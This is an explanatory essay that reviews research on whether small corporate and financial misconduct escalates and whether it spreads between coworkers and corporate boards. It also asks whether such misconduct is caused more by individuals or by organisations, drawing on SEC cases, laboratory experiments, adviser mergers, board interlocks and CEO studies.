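Suppose a company earns $95 million in a year when analysts expect $100 million. The chief executive expects next year to be better, so she meets the forecast by recording some of next year's sales early, enough to add $5 million to profit. She can't count those sales again, so next year's profit starts $5 million short (accountants call this a reversal). If true profit doesn't improve, she has to make up that $5 million as well as the new gap between true profit and the forecast. The analysts, who believe the company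 is growing, raise their forecast by $5 million a year.

| Year | Forecast ($ million) | True profit | Gap | Profit already used the year before | Profit she must take from the following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 105 | 95 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 110 | 95 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 115 | 95 | 20 | 30 | 50 |

True profit never changes, but by the fourth year the overstatement is ten times as large. If the analysts had kept their forecast at $100 million, the overstatement would have grown from $5 million to $20 million.

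Delaying the correction also increases the shortfall the company must report. If the chief executive stops in the second year, the company reports $90 million and misses its forecast by $15 million. If she waits until the fourth year, it reports $65 million and misses by $50 million. This can happen without her becoming any less honest. This situation also gives the strongest support for White's policy, because a regulator who forces a correction in the second year prevents the larger overstatement in the fourth.

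The mechanism works only for breaches that leave something to cover up. A driver fined for speeding, for example, doesn't have to speed again to hide the first offence. For most of the minor offences in the research on executives and companies, escalation would instead have to come from the offender getting used to breaking rules or getting better at excusing it.

### Forty-nine enforcement cases

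Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, looked for escalation at 49 companies that were the subject of SEC enforcement releases between 1996 and 2003. They classed 13 cases as fraud because the SEC said the main motive was personal gain and made at least one executive give up money. They called the other 36 "misreporting". In 26 of those, the main motive was to hit a target, such as an internal budget or a Wall Street forecast, and in six it was to raise the share price before the company sought outside funding.

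They argue that the misreporting cases began with optimism. A manager either made an honest judgement that proved too optimistic, or deliberately overstated profit a little because she expected a good year to make up the difference. When the good year didn't come, she deliberately misstated the accounts by a larger amount. The SEC alleged deliberate misstatements in these cases as well as in the fraud cases. At least one executive went to jail in 14% of the misreporting cases, compared with over 45% of the fraud cases.

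The median misstatement at the misreporting companies grew by 18% from the first year to the second, and by 26% from the second to the third. This growth is consistent with escalation, but much slower than in the invented example. The two increases together come to about 49%, so the typical first-year misstatement was already about two-thirds the size of the typical third-year one. Many cases ended before the third year, so the third-year median comes from fewer companies. If the companies with larger misstatements kept misreporting for longer, the median would rise even if no single company's misstatement grew.

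Schrand and Zechman paired each misreporting company with a company of similar size, in a similar industry, that the SEC had not pursued. Underlying profit (profit without the misstatement) fell by a median of 38% in the first year at the misreporting companies and by 31% at the others. Bad luck therefore doesn't explain why only one group misreported, and Schrand and Zechman conclude that the executives who misreported were more optimistic. But the figures also fit the stable-trait explanation, that these executives were more willing to bend the rules. The direct evidence of optimism is mixed. The misreporting companies were hiring while their performance fell, which suggests that managers expected a recovery. But their executives were mostly similar to the others in education and gender, which the study uses as rough indicators of overconfidence.

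The 13 frauds, among which Schrand and Zechman include Adelphia, Enron, HealthSouth and Tyco, don't follow the escalation pattern. Underlying profit fell by a median of 143% in the first year, so a typical company went from a profit to a loss. Profit then roughly levelled off and began to recover. The misstatements showed no rising pattern, and the executives kept misstating even as the business improved. These companies also more often reported invented sales, rather than real sales recorded too early. Thirteen companies are too few to rule out escalation, but the cases with the clearest intent to deceive seem to have started large.

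### Companies that kept beating forecasts

Pressure may build well before a company falsifies its accounts. *Maintaining a Reputation for Consistently Beating Earnings Expectations* (Chu, Dechow and colleagues, 2018) studied 136 companies that the SEC had identified as manipulating their annual profits between 1985 and 2010. In the three years before the manipulation began, these companies met or beat analysts' quarterly forecasts 86% of the time, compared with 75% for other companies and 78% for companies matched for size, growth and debt.

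The manipulators beat the forecasts by less as the manipulation approached, from 21 cents a share three years before to 7 cents in the year before. When the manipulation ended, they typically missed the forecasts. Chu and colleagues think that investors pay a premium for shares in a company that never disappoints, and that executives will then do almost anything to keep the premium. The executives first use the accounting choices that the rules allow, and break the rules once those run out.

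The first half of that explanation has better support than the second. Meeting a forecast is not misconduct, and the large early margins suggest that these companies really were doing well. Chu and colleagues did not observe whether the executives used legal accounting tricks in those years, so they can't show that small manipulation came before large. They do show that companies under unusual pressure to keep up a run of good results are somewhat more likely to falsify them. When they compared similar companies, they also found no sign that overconfident chief executives were more likely to manipulate results, which weakens the explanation that Schrand and Zechman prefer.

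### Thirteen executives look back

The most vivid evidence for escalation comes from people who committed fraud. For *Boiling the Frog Slowly*, Suh, Sweeney and colleagues interviewed 13 former executives, nearly all in finance, who had faced criminal charges over major accounting frauds. Each interview lasted about two to three hours and included a question about the first time the executive remembered "crossing the line".

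Most of the 13 described moving into fraud in small steps. The accounting chief of one business unit recalled that head office asked for more profit every quarter, and that he gradually came to see the unit's methods as normal. Some couldn't say when they had first done something wrong, and three still denied that they had. None had a criminal background before the fraud, so a search for serious convictions would have found nothing on any of them.

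There are good reasons to discount these stories. Suh and colleagues had contact details for 104 executives, and most of them declined or didn't reply. The interviews took place years after the events, so the executives had plenty of time to settle on an account of themselves. "I slid into it" is more flattering than "I decided to do it", and it is also what listeners expect to hear. Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro found in *On the Highway to Hell* that people think someone who has acted immorally is more likely to do so in the future than to have done so in the past. An interviewee or researcher who shares that intuition will tend to remember or notice the steps that fit it.

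Suh and colleagues also describe cases of fraud that did not develop gradually. In their account, some executives made a deliberate choice to help the company, and others stumbled into fraud while trying to fix a chaotic accounting system.

### The overstatements that went no further

All three studies started with companies or people that the authorities had already caught, so they can't show how often a small overstatement leads to a large one. In the invented example, a true profit of $110 million in the second year would have covered both the forecast and the reversal, and probably nobody would have known about the overstatement.

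Studying only the executives the SEC catches can make escalation look more common than it is. Suppose 1,000 chief executives each overstate profit by $5 million. For 900 of them, the next year's profit is high enough to absorb the overstatement, and they never do it again. The other 100 go on to larger overstatements, and the SEC catches 20 of them. A researcher who studies those 20 will find that all of them started small and escalated, even though 900 of the original 1,000 stopped after one. The SEC is also more likely to notice an overstatement that has grown, so its cases would show growth even if most overstatements shrank.

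How researchers choose their cases can make this worse. Chu and colleagues left out companies that had manipulated a quarter's profit but reported the right figure for the full year. That was reasonable for their purposes, but it removed the companies that overstated a little and then corrected it. The opposite problem also arises, because the SEC can allege only what it can document. A fraud that appears to have started large may have started smaller without leaving evidence.

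Chu and colleagues partly remedy this by also reporting how common runs of good results are among ordinary companies. Manipulators had a perfect year, meeting or beating the forecast in all four quarters, in 55% of the years when they were falsifying their accounts. Ordinary companies did so in 43% of 43,939 company-years. The likelihood ratio of a perfect year is therefore only about 1.3. In their data, the SEC identified manipulation in about 0.9% of all company-years and about 1.1% of perfect years. An investor who treated every perfect year as a sign of manipulation would be wrong almost 99 times out of 100, unless a great deal of manipulation went undetected.

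A better test would be to follow companies after they manage earnings in small ways. A 2002 study by Bartov and others, described by Chu and colleagues, comes closest. It found that companies that seemed to have used accounting choices to meet forecasts later had better profits than other companies. On its face, this suggests that many companies overstate profits slightly because they expect a good year, and then have one. But researchers can only estimate how much of a company's profit comes from accounting choices. These estimates tend to be wrong for fast-growing companies in particular, so some of the companies in the study may have been growing rather than managing earnings.

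No study seems to have taken a large group of companies with proven small overstatements and counted how many went on to commit fraud. Without such a study, the accounting evidence supports the claim that escalation sometimes happens but gives little indication of how often.

### Cheating in the laboratory

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers also observe the people who stop. They can also assign people at random to face small temptations first.

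In *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) tested whether people behave worse when opportunities for misconduct grow gradually. In their four-part study, gradual increases made it easier for people to persuade themselves that cheating was acceptable, a process called moral disengagement. In one experiment, the researchers prevented cheating by asking participants to think about risks and bad outcomes just before they had the chance to cheat, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. The researchers advise managers to deal with minor misconduct before it escalates. That may be sensible, but the experiment doesn't show that stopping a small offence prevents a later large one, because the prompt discouraged cheating directly.

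Two years later, another group of researchers found the opposite. In the four experiments in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017), some participants could pay a large bribe straight away, while others reached that point through smaller corrupt acts. Participants were more likely to engage in severe corruption when the opportunity came abruptly. In the first experiment, with 86 students, the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times as high in the abrupt group, according to Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*. The ratio of odds is larger than the ratio of people who paid. If 20% of the gradual group had paid the large bribe, for example, about 55% of the abrupt group would have.

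One possible reason is that a person who bribes in stages has to justify it to himself several times, while a person who pays one large bribe has to do so only once. The two sets of experiments also used different tasks, so both results could be right. People might escalate gradually when they are cheating for small sums of money, but go straight to serious misconduct when a single act will win them a prize. It is hard to know which task is more like running a company, where the steps take years and the penalties include prison. The 13 accounting frauds that seem to have started large are more consistent with the bribery results.

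### Does lying get easier with practice?

If people do escalate, one explanation is that dishonesty feels bad at first and the feeling wears off. In *The brain adapts to dishonesty*, Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016) asked participants to estimate how much money was in pictures of jars of pennies and to advise a partner on the amount. In some rounds, a participant could gain by misleading the partner. In a baseline condition, honesty earned the most for both, so the researchers could measure dishonesty as the difference between the estimates participants gave in the two conditions, without asking anyone to lie or admit to lying.

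The lies grew over time only when the liar gained from them. Participants lied most when a lie also benefited their partner, according to Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*. Twenty-five participants did the task in a brain scanner. According to the review *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, self-serving lies produced less and less activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain that responds to emotion, and a larger drop predicted a larger increase in dishonesty on the next round.

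The behaviour is better evidence than the scans. The amygdala responds to many things, so a falling signal doesn't prove that guilt is fading, and 25 people is a small sample for linking brain activity to later choices. The rise in lying is harder to dismiss, because boredom or practice should also have affected the rounds in which only the partner gained.

Other researchers have not always found the same rise. In the first experiment of *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, dishonesty showed a loose downward trend over time. The researchers suggest the method of payment may explain the difference. Garrett and colleagues paid participants for one randomly chosen round, while the later experiment paid for every correct round, so its participants may have got used to the money as well as to the lying. The later experiment was not a direct replication, and nobody seems to have published a direct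 replication of the full brain study or of the experiments by Welsh and colleagues.

In another laboratory game, dishonesty did increase from one period to the next, and players who deviated more from the truth in one period were more dishonest in the next (*In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members’ Decision-Making Behavior*). But some players may have been more dishonest throughout, which would produce the second result without any escalation.

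People are more likely to cheat at their last opportunity in a series, a pattern that *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) calls the cheat-at-the-end effect. More cheating in the final rounds of an experiment may therefore reflect people waiting for their last chance rather than escalation.

### Failing to notice other people's misconduct

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports the best-known experiment on slippery slopes. It tested whether watchdogs, such as auditors, are more likely to accept misconduct that develops gradually, not whether small misconduct grows into large misconduct. In the first of four studies, 76 people looked at pictures of a jar that held about $10 in pennies and decided whether to approve someone else's estimate of its value. Approving a higher estimate earned them more, but they risked a $5 penalty if a random check showed that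 the estimate was more than 10% off.

For one group, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups then saw the same estimates for the last six rounds. The group that saw the gradual rise approved 52% of these inflated estimates, and the group that saw the sudden jump approved 24%.

Part of the gap may have come from honest mistakes about how much money the jar held. In the second study, 74 participants also made their own estimates and were paid only if their estimates were accurate. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and the others guessed $10.23. The first group had partly come to believe that the jar held more money, which is different from tolerating a lie. Even taken at face value, the result would help explain why auditors miss a growing fraud, but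 not why people commit fraud.

The result is now in doubt. Bazerman took part in a direct replication of one of the paper's studies, and it failed. In February 2025 he wrote that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. His statement was published by Many Co-Authors, a project in which Francesca Gino's collaborators report where the data in their joint papers came from. FORRT's list of attempts to replicate findings from the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* also records one failed replication of the paper and no successful ones, though this may be the same attempt.

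The investigations of Gino's work add a separate reason for doubt. In 2023 Data Colada, a blog that checks published research for signs of fabrication, presented evidence of fake data in four of her papers. The 2009 paper was not one of them, and Gino has denied falsifying data. But the bloggers said they believed many more of her papers contained fake data, "perhaps dozens", according to Error Statistics' *A new generation of poster children of fraud in behavioral science* (2023). Bazerman reported to Many Co-Authors that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies in the 2009 paper, that he never had the raw data, and that he does not have the data needed to reproduce the results. This doesn't show that the data are false, but the study should carry almost no weight because outsiders can't easily check the data and a replication has failed.

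The brain study is less closely connected to the same controversy. One of its authors, Dan Ariely, also co-wrote a 2012 paper on honesty with Gino and Bazerman, which FORRT lists as retracted. That alone is no reason to reject the brain study's data, but it makes an independent replication more valuable.

### Do people make up for bad behaviour?

Some psychologists have proposed that people keep a rough moral balance, doing something good after behaving badly to restore their self-image, and allowing themselves a lapse after behaving well. If that were generally true, a small offence would often make the next one less likely, and escalation would be uncommon.

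There is poor evidence for the idea of a moral balance, in which people offset good behaviour with bad and bad behaviour with good. A 2009 study by Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin found that people who had written about their own good qualities gave less to charity and cooperated less. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* repeated the work with samples of 105, 150 and 940 people and did not confirm the result in any of them. It concludes that the idea does not yet have strong support. These attempts tested whether good behaviour leads to bad, so they leave open whether people who have behaved badly try to make up for it.

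That question is hard to answer from company records, because a company that regulators have just caught has practical reasons to improve whether or not anyone there feels guilty. A better test would need small offences that the offender knew about but regulators hadn't detected, and researchers can rarely observe those outside a laboratory.

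## Does misconduct spread between coworkers and between boards?

Misconduct can also spread to more people, even if no single offender gets worse. A financial adviser who trades a client's account too often might teach a colleague how to do it, or let her see that nobody minds. If this is common, stopping one offence would prevent others.

Cases where misconduct seems to spread between coworkers are easy to find. After Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage with a reputation for fraud, was expelled, many of its advisers moved to other firms, and their new coworkers soon began to commit similar frauds. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015) tell this story in an early version of *Is Fraud Contagious?* but don't treat it as proof. A firm willing to hire people from Stratton Oakmont may already have had advisers willing to cheat.

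Offenders tend to end up at the same firms, partly because advisers with clean records leave when misconduct rises, as Gelman and Shoham found. Many offenders would therefore be coworkers even if none had influenced another.

Colleagues also share a manager. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Supervisor Informal Authority and Employee Financial Misconduct*, tracked branch supervisors at American advisory firms as they changed employers. The identity of the supervisor explained 2.3 times as much of the variation in branches' misconduct rates as the identity of the firm did, though in the most cautious estimate the two explained about the same amount. So if two advisers in one office start offending in the same year, the cause may be a new supervisor who doesn't check their trades, even if the advisers never discussed it.

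### Mergers as a test

When two advisory firms merge, some advisers get new coworkers they did not choose. Dimmock and colleagues used mergers to test whether coworkers influence each other's conduct or whether similar people just end up working together. Suppose both firms have branches in Atlanta and Boston, and only the target firm's Atlanta advisers have a history of misconduct. After the merger, the acquirer's Atlanta advisers get coworkers with past offenses, and its Boston advisers get coworkers with clean records. If the Atlanta advisers then offend more than the Boston advisers, the cause can't be something that affects their whole firm, such as a new pay scheme or whatever led to the merger. The study includes a separate fixed effect for each firm in each merger, which restricts the analysis to comparisons between branches of the same firm.

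The 2015 draft covers 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011. It counts customer complaints as misconduct unless the customer withdrew them or an arbitration panel dismissed them. Dimmock and colleagues measured the new coworkers' misconduct in the three years before the merger and the adviser's in the three years after it, so the adviser can't have influenced the coworkers' misconduct they measured.

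Dimmock and colleagues (2018) report that advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if their new coworkers had a history of it (38% in the draft). About 1.8% of the advisers in the draft offended in the three years after a merger, so an increase of that size means six or seven extra offenders for every 1,000 advisers exposed. The draft classifies a group of new coworkers as high-misconduct if more than 1.14% of them had offended, so one past offender among 80 people is enough.

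Dimmock and colleagues tested whether the result could be due to chance by randomly reassigning advisers to branches within their merged firm 5,000 times and repeating the analysis each time. The largest estimate from these random assignments was less than half the actual estimate. The effect also remained when they compared only branches of the same firm in the same county, so local customers or regulators are unlikely to explain it.

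Lax supervision is harder to rule out, because an adviser who joins a new branch may get a new boss as well as new coworkers. The estimate barely changed when the researchers controlled for supervisors who had records themselves, or when they dropped all the advisers who were supervisors. Those checks would miss a lax supervisor with a clean record. But Dimmock and colleagues also compared the acquirer's advisers with the target's in each merger. They assume that the acquirer's supervision usually survives, which seems reasonable, and in that case the acquirer's advisers mostly keep the oversight they already had. If supervision were the real cause, new coworkers should have affected the acquirer's advisers much less than the target's, but the effect was similar for both.

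### Who influences whom

The effect was stronger when one of the past offenders was within five years of the adviser's age or of the same ethnicity, as one would expect if misconduct spreads through friendships at work. In the draft, though, both results are only marginally significant. Dimmock and colleagues inferred ethnicity from surnames. Their method classed about 90% of advisers as white and had trouble identifying Black advisers, so the ethnicity test depends on a small minority of the sample. The age result may partly reflect the number of offenders, because a group with more offenders is more likely to include one close to the adviser's age. Similarity isn't required, since Gerken says the effect is still significant between coworkers of different ethnicities, according to the Gatton College of Business and Economics' *Gatton Prof Finds Financial Fraud Can Be Contagious*.

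Good conduct did not spread in the same way. Gerken's explanation, from an interview with McQuater in *Viral actions*, is that people learn little from seeing a colleague behave well, because they expect it, whereas seeing one cheat shocks them into reconsidering what they could gain or lose by cheating. That fits the idea that advisers learn from one another better than the idea that they merely conform, since conformity should spread good conduct too. But an improvement might also be harder to detect because so few advisers offend.

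McQuater also reports the study's "social multiplier" of 1.59, meaning each case of misconduct leads to another 0.59 cases among colleagues. This seems larger than the main result, a 37% increase on a three-year rate of just under 2%. If a merger introduces 30 advisers to one past offender, that increase produces about 0.2 extra offenders among them. The multiplier presumably includes more colleagues and longer chains of influence, and it depends on more assumptions than the comparison between branches.

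### When mergers reduce misconduct

Mergers seem to reduce misconduct overall. *Misconduct Synergies* (Tookes and Yimfor, 2025) found that new disclosures of employee misconduct at investment advisory firms fell by 17% to 22% after mergers. The size of the fall is uncertain, since the 2021 draft put it at 25% to 34%, but both versions found a decline.

The main reason is that offenders leave. The target's advisers with misconduct on record were significantly more likely to leave than their colleagues after a merger, but not before it. In the 2021 draft, Tookes and Yimfor estimated what would have happened if the leavers who stayed in the industry had remained at the merged firm, by adding their later offences to the firm's total. On that calculation, misconduct would have stayed flat or even risen.

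Their result and the coworker result can both be true, because Tookes and Yimfor asked whether a firm has less misconduct after a merger than before, whereas Dimmock and colleagues asked whether some of its branches have more than others. Suppose a merged firm has 40 past offenders, who would commit six new offences over three years, and 960 clean advisers, who would commit 14. If 30 of the offenders leave, the firm has four or five fewer offences. If the ten who stay meet 100 clean advisers and make them 37% more likely to offend, that adds about half an offence. The firm's total falls from 20 to about 16, even though misconduct has spread inside it. Tookes and Yimfor reconcile the two findings in much the same way.

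Customers as a whole may gain much less than the firm does, because many of the employees who leave stay in the industry. Tookes and Yimfor conclude that mergers redistribute misconduct between firms. If coworkers influence each other, the new colleagues of those who leave will be exposed to their influence.

In the 2021 draft, Tookes and Yimfor also found that firms tend to merge with firms like themselves. They paired every target with every firm that made an acquisition in the same year. Of these pairs, 2.26% were real mergers, compared with 4.15% of the pairs in which both firms had recent disclosures. A study that simply compared firms before and after merging with a bad partner would therefore confuse the partner's influence with the firm's choice of partner. Dimmock and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing branches within a firm, provided that firms don't choose their partners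 because of particular branches.

### Directors who sit on two boards

Many companies share a director with another company, and that director can see how one treats its accounts and carry the idea to the other. Researchers call this link a board interlock. Chiu, Teoh and Tian's *Board Interlocks and Earnings Management Contagion* (2010) tests whether earnings management spreads this way, using American restatements from 1997 to mid-2002. The typical board in the sample had nine members and about five links to other boards.

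A company had 48% higher odds of restating its accounts if it shared a director with a company that had restated in the same year or the previous two. The corresponding increase in probability was 27% of the average probability of a restatement. However, a director who has just been through a restatement may insist that their other board check the books, and a resulting restatement would be a case of good conduct spreading.

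Chiu and colleagues therefore also looked at the earlier years, when companies were entering the false figures in their accounts. Sharing a director with a company that was manipulating its earnings at the time roughly doubled the likelihood that a company was doing the same, while sharing one with a non-manipulator reduced it. This only partly solves the problem, because the study identified manipulation only from later restatements. If one company's restatement prompts a shared director to expose old errors at another, both will appear in the data as manipulators during the same years, while two manipulators that never restated will appear clean.

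Two companies that share a director might also both manipulate their earnings because the director is lax, rather than because the practice spread from one to the other. The 2010 draft tests this in several ways. If companies were recruiting directors for their laxity, the link should have been stronger when the director had moved from a company that was already manipulating its earnings, but it was not. The timing of the connection also mattered, which a fixed trait would not explain. But in the draft, the effect weakens once the analysis allows for companies and directors of similar character finding each other. In the published version, *Board interlocks and earnings management contagion* (2013), the effect survives controls for fixed differences between firms and between directors. It is also stronger for irregularities than for honest errors, and when the shared director has a leadership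 or accounting role, such as a seat on the audit committee.

Backdated stock options provide clearer evidence of spread in one respect, because companies kept the practice secret. Hundreds of them are unlikely to have invented it separately or copied it from public documents. Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby (2009), in *Option Backdating and Board Interlocks*, found that a company was more likely to start backdating if one of its directors sat on the board of a company that had already done so. The increase was about a third of the average probability. If 3% of companies would otherwise start in a given period, for example, a shared director would raise that to about 4%. Companies were also more likely to start when the directors received options at the same time, so self-interest probably contributed to the spread.

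Bizjak and colleagues found that sharing an auditor or a location with other backdaters, like sharing a director, helped to explain which companies started backdating. *How Do Accounting Practices Spread?* found that the odds of backdating were 53% to 88% higher when a company's law firm had another client that backdated, even after accounting for shared directors and location. Its hypothesis is that executives became less uneasy about backdating once their lawyers told them that others were doing it. Another possible explanation is that companies that wanted to backdate chose law firms that wouldn't object.

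The evidence on location is less consistent. Parsons, Sulaeman and Titman (2018), in *The Geography of Financial Misconduct*, found that a company's financial misconduct rises with that of its neighbours, especially neighbours of similar size or with chief executives of similar age. They attribute this to peer influence. But local waves of corporate misconduct coincided with waves of political fraud, so companies and politicians may have been responding to the same local conditions. When Chiu and colleagues compared location with board links, they found that location had no significant effect on earnings management.

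### Directors who learn the other lesson

When a company has to restate its accounts, its directors can also become more careful elsewhere. Chen, Goh and colleagues (2012), in *Spillover effects of restatements on the financial reporting behavior of board-interlocked firms*, studied companies that shared a director with a company that had restated its accounts. In the following year, these companies had lower discretionary accruals than comparison companies. Discretionary accruals are researchers' estimate of how much of a company's profit depends on unusual accounting choices, so lower accruals suggest more cautious accounting. The effect was greater when the director sat on the second company's audit committee or stayed on its board.

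This is compatible with the work on earnings management if what a director learns depends on timing. While the manipulation is still secret and profitable, he learns that it works. Once it becomes public, investors worry about his other companies, and Chen and colleagues think this worry pushes him to act. This also supports the suspicion that linked restatements are partly clean-ups. A director's involvement in a past scandal is therefore an ambiguous sign for someone assessing a company. His involvement may be a worse sign before the scandal becomes public, but outsiders can't know about it then.

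Most of this research is correlational. *Shared Directors, Shared Decisions* (Shi, 2025) has a better design but applies it to lawful decisions. Many American boards make members retire at a fixed age, often 72. When a shared director reaches that age, the link between the two companies tends to break for a reason unrelated to either company's plans. If directors carry decisions from one board to another, the companies should copy each other less after the link breaks.

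Shi found this for starting a dividend, raising one sharply, issuing new shares and splitting shares. The link raised the chance of copying by about 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points. It had no clear effect on four other decisions, including share buybacks and dividend cuts. Long-serving, less busy directors had more influence.

So shared directors seem to cause companies to act alike, at least a little. It's less clear that this applies to false accounts. Boards vote on dividends, but executives who falsify profits often hide it from the board, and directors can't spread a practice they don't know about. Backdating is closer to Shi's cases, because boards have authority over executives' pay and option grants.

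### What a colleague's record is worth

The studies of coworkers and boards mostly examine whether one kind of misconduct leads to more of the same kind. Dimmock and colleagues combine all complaints into a single measure, and the board studies link restatements to restatements and backdating to backdating. Misconduct could spread from one small breach to ten without any of them becoming a serious violation. Mary Jo White's claim that minor violations feed bigger ones requires offences to get worse, which none of these studies tests.

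Whether colleagues corrupted each other or merely chose each other matters less for prediction, because either way one person's record is evidence about the people around him. Dimmock and colleagues found that, before any adjustment, advisers whose existing coworkers had offended were 1.1 percentage points more likely to offend in the three years after a merger than advisers whose coworkers had not. That gap is sizeable given the average of 1.8%.

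An adviser's own record predicts future misconduct far better than coworkers' records do. Advisers who had offended in the three years before a merger were about nine times as likely as others to offend in the three years after, while past misconduct by new coworkers raises the risk by only about a third. A coworker's record is most useful for judging someone who has no record yet, but about 98 in 100 such advisers who join an offender's branch will not offend in the next three years.

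If misconduct spreads between coworkers, some clean records would also be less reassuring. When an offender leaves a firm, his disclosures on the public register go with him, but any colleagues who learned his methods stay, with no disclosures of their own. The firm's record then probably looks better than its conduct.

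## Is the cause the person or the organisation?

Unlike an adviser's record, which follows him to a new firm, a company's record stays with the company when its chief executive leaves. How well it predicts the company's conduct under her successor depends on whether she or the organisation caused the violations.

Researchers call this the debate between bad apples and bad barrels. A bad apple is a person who would break the rules in most jobs, and a bad barrel is an organisation that leads ordinary people to break them. When staff at the US bank Wells Fargo opened fake accounts for customers, the bank treated them as bad apples and dismissed 5,300 workers. Ji, Rozenbaum and Welch report in *Weak Corporate Culture Creates Risk of Inaccurate Financial Reporting* that a member of Congress objected at a 2016 hearing that a thousand dismissals a year could happen only in a culture that allowed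 the misconduct.

Wells Fargo is unlikely to have hired 5,300 dishonest people by chance, which suggests that its culture contributed. But one person at the top can create a bad culture. Linda Thomsen, as the SEC's head of enforcement, said that employees "take their cues from the top" (quoted in Biggerstaff et al.). If she was right, a new chief executive could eventually improve the culture too.

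*Bad Apple or Bad Barrel?* adds a third possible cause, the society around the person and the organisation (the "larder"), which can corrupt good people even in good organisations. A company's industry is part of that society. Kedia and colleagues found that an industry's violations predict false accounts at its member companies. They quote a convicted executive who said his ethics were in line with those of his company and his industry. If he was right, replacing him would have changed little.

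### Surveys and experiments

The main synthesis of research on unethical decisions in organisations is *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) covering more than 30 years of work. It sorts the possible causes into features of the person, the organisation, and the decision itself, such as how much harm it would do. Kish-Gephart and colleagues conclude that unethical choices have many causes and call for more studies that test the different kinds of cause together. CIPD, a professional body for human resources, later reviewed the evidence under a similar three-part title, *Rotten apples, bad barrels and sticky situations* (2019).

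Some of the pooled studies measured only what people said they intended to do, which may differ from what they would actually do. For several of the causes, Kish-Gephart and colleagues unexpectedly found a stronger link with actual behaviour than with intentions. They suggest that people sometimes act on impulse rather than after weighing the options. If so, studies of intentions may understate some causes of misconduct.

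A harder problem is that the same employee often describes both his own conduct and his employer's. Someone who cheats has a reason to describe his workplace as tolerant of cheating, which would make the organisation look worse than it is.

Company documents are no better as a measure of the organisation. Kedia and colleagues cite a 1987 study of 212 companies' codes of ethics, which found little or no association between the codes and illegal behaviour.

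### Chief executives who change companies

People who have worked at more than one company provide better evidence, because researchers can see whether the misconduct moves with them. Kedia and colleagues expected to find that the problem lay with organisations. An early version of their study, *Culture of weak compliance and financial reporting risk* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Luo, 2015), describes it as an attempt to correct researchers' excessive focus on "bad apples". When they followed 298 chief executives who had changed companies, they found signs that both the person and the organisation played a part.

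With a fixed effect for each chief executive, a company's past violations still predicted false accounts in six of eight versions of the test. This implies that if a chief executive moves from a company with few violations to one with many, false accounts are more likely at the second company. The differences between chief executives were also statistically significant in six of the eight versions.

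The evidence about the company is more convincing than the evidence about the chief executive. The analysis controls for industry but has no fixed effect for each company, so a chief executive's estimated effect includes the effect of any lasting features of the companies she ran. If she moved between two companies with unusually complicated accounts, she would look like the cause of their restatements.

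The company's record isn't a pure measure of the company either. Because it covers five years, a chief executive who has been in charge that long is responsible for all of it. (The sample also contains 5,769 company-years, or more than 19 for each chief executive in a 14-year period. It therefore seems to include years in which somebody else ran these companies.)

*Three Essays on Misconduct and Reporting Outcomes* (Kutter, 2022) used fixed effects for companies and chief executives to separate a chief executive's influence from a company's usual level of violations. This is possible when chief executives move between companies. The data cover 28,590 violations of federal rules between 2000 and 2018, but the test of individual chief executives uses only 272 companies. 149 chief executives moved, and another 477 worked at the same companies but did not move. The identity of the chief executive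 accounted for at least 56% of the explained variation in the number of violations.

That figure is a share of only the variation in violations that the statistical model explained, so it is not the chief executive's share of the blame. A model with a separate term for each of 626 people will also fit some variation by chance. For people who never moved between companies, the term includes whatever else changed at the company during their time there, such as the arrival of a new head of safety.

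Kutter also found that chief executives associated with more workplace-safety violations tended to be associated with more environmental and employment violations. They were not associated with more financial offences, and some of the correlations were negative. This counts against the theory that the same disregard for rules leads a chief executive both to neglect safety and to falsify accounts. Kedia and colleagues found that violations in areas such as safety predict false accounts, so the link they found may come from the company or its industry rather than the chief executive. But only about 2% of the violations in Kutter's data were financial, which makes a chief executive's influence on them hard to estimate.

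A chief executive who presides over many violations does not necessarily have a bad character. In Kutter's data, chief executives who were better at turning a company's resources into revenue had slightly more violations. Among companies with at least one violation, a one-standard-deviation increase in this ability was associated with 2.1% more violations and 9.4% higher penalties. The pattern held for non-financial offences but not financial ones. Pressure for results might explain it. If so, replacing the chief executive without changing the targets may not reduce violations.

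For false accounts, the chief financial officer (CFO) may matter more than the CEO. In another of the essays, Kutter and Katharina Weiß found that CFOs accounted for 43% of the explained variation in misreporting, compared with 27% for CEOs. For apparently deliberate misstatements, the CEO's influence was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for the CFO's. These shares have the same weaknesses as the 56%, but they are some reason for an observer to check whether the CFO has changed too.

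### Inspectors at different garages

Chief executives can change the companies they join, which makes it hard to separate the person's influence from the organisation's. Car inspectors have much less power over the garages where they work. Pierce and Snyder (2008), in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, studied vehicle emissions tests in a northern US state, where garages had a motive to pass polluting cars illegally because satisfied customers come back. Of the 14,766 inspectors, 1,104 worked at more than one garage in 2003 and 2004.

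Pierce and Snyder tested whether the 1,104 inspectors passed more cars when they worked at lenient garages. They estimated each garage's leniency from tests by its other inspectors, adjusting for each car's age, mileage and model. When an inspector moved to a garage with a pass rate 10 percentage points higher, his own pass rate rose by about 2 points. The change came almost immediately, which suggests that inspectors were responding to instructions or incentives rather than slowly absorbing a culture.

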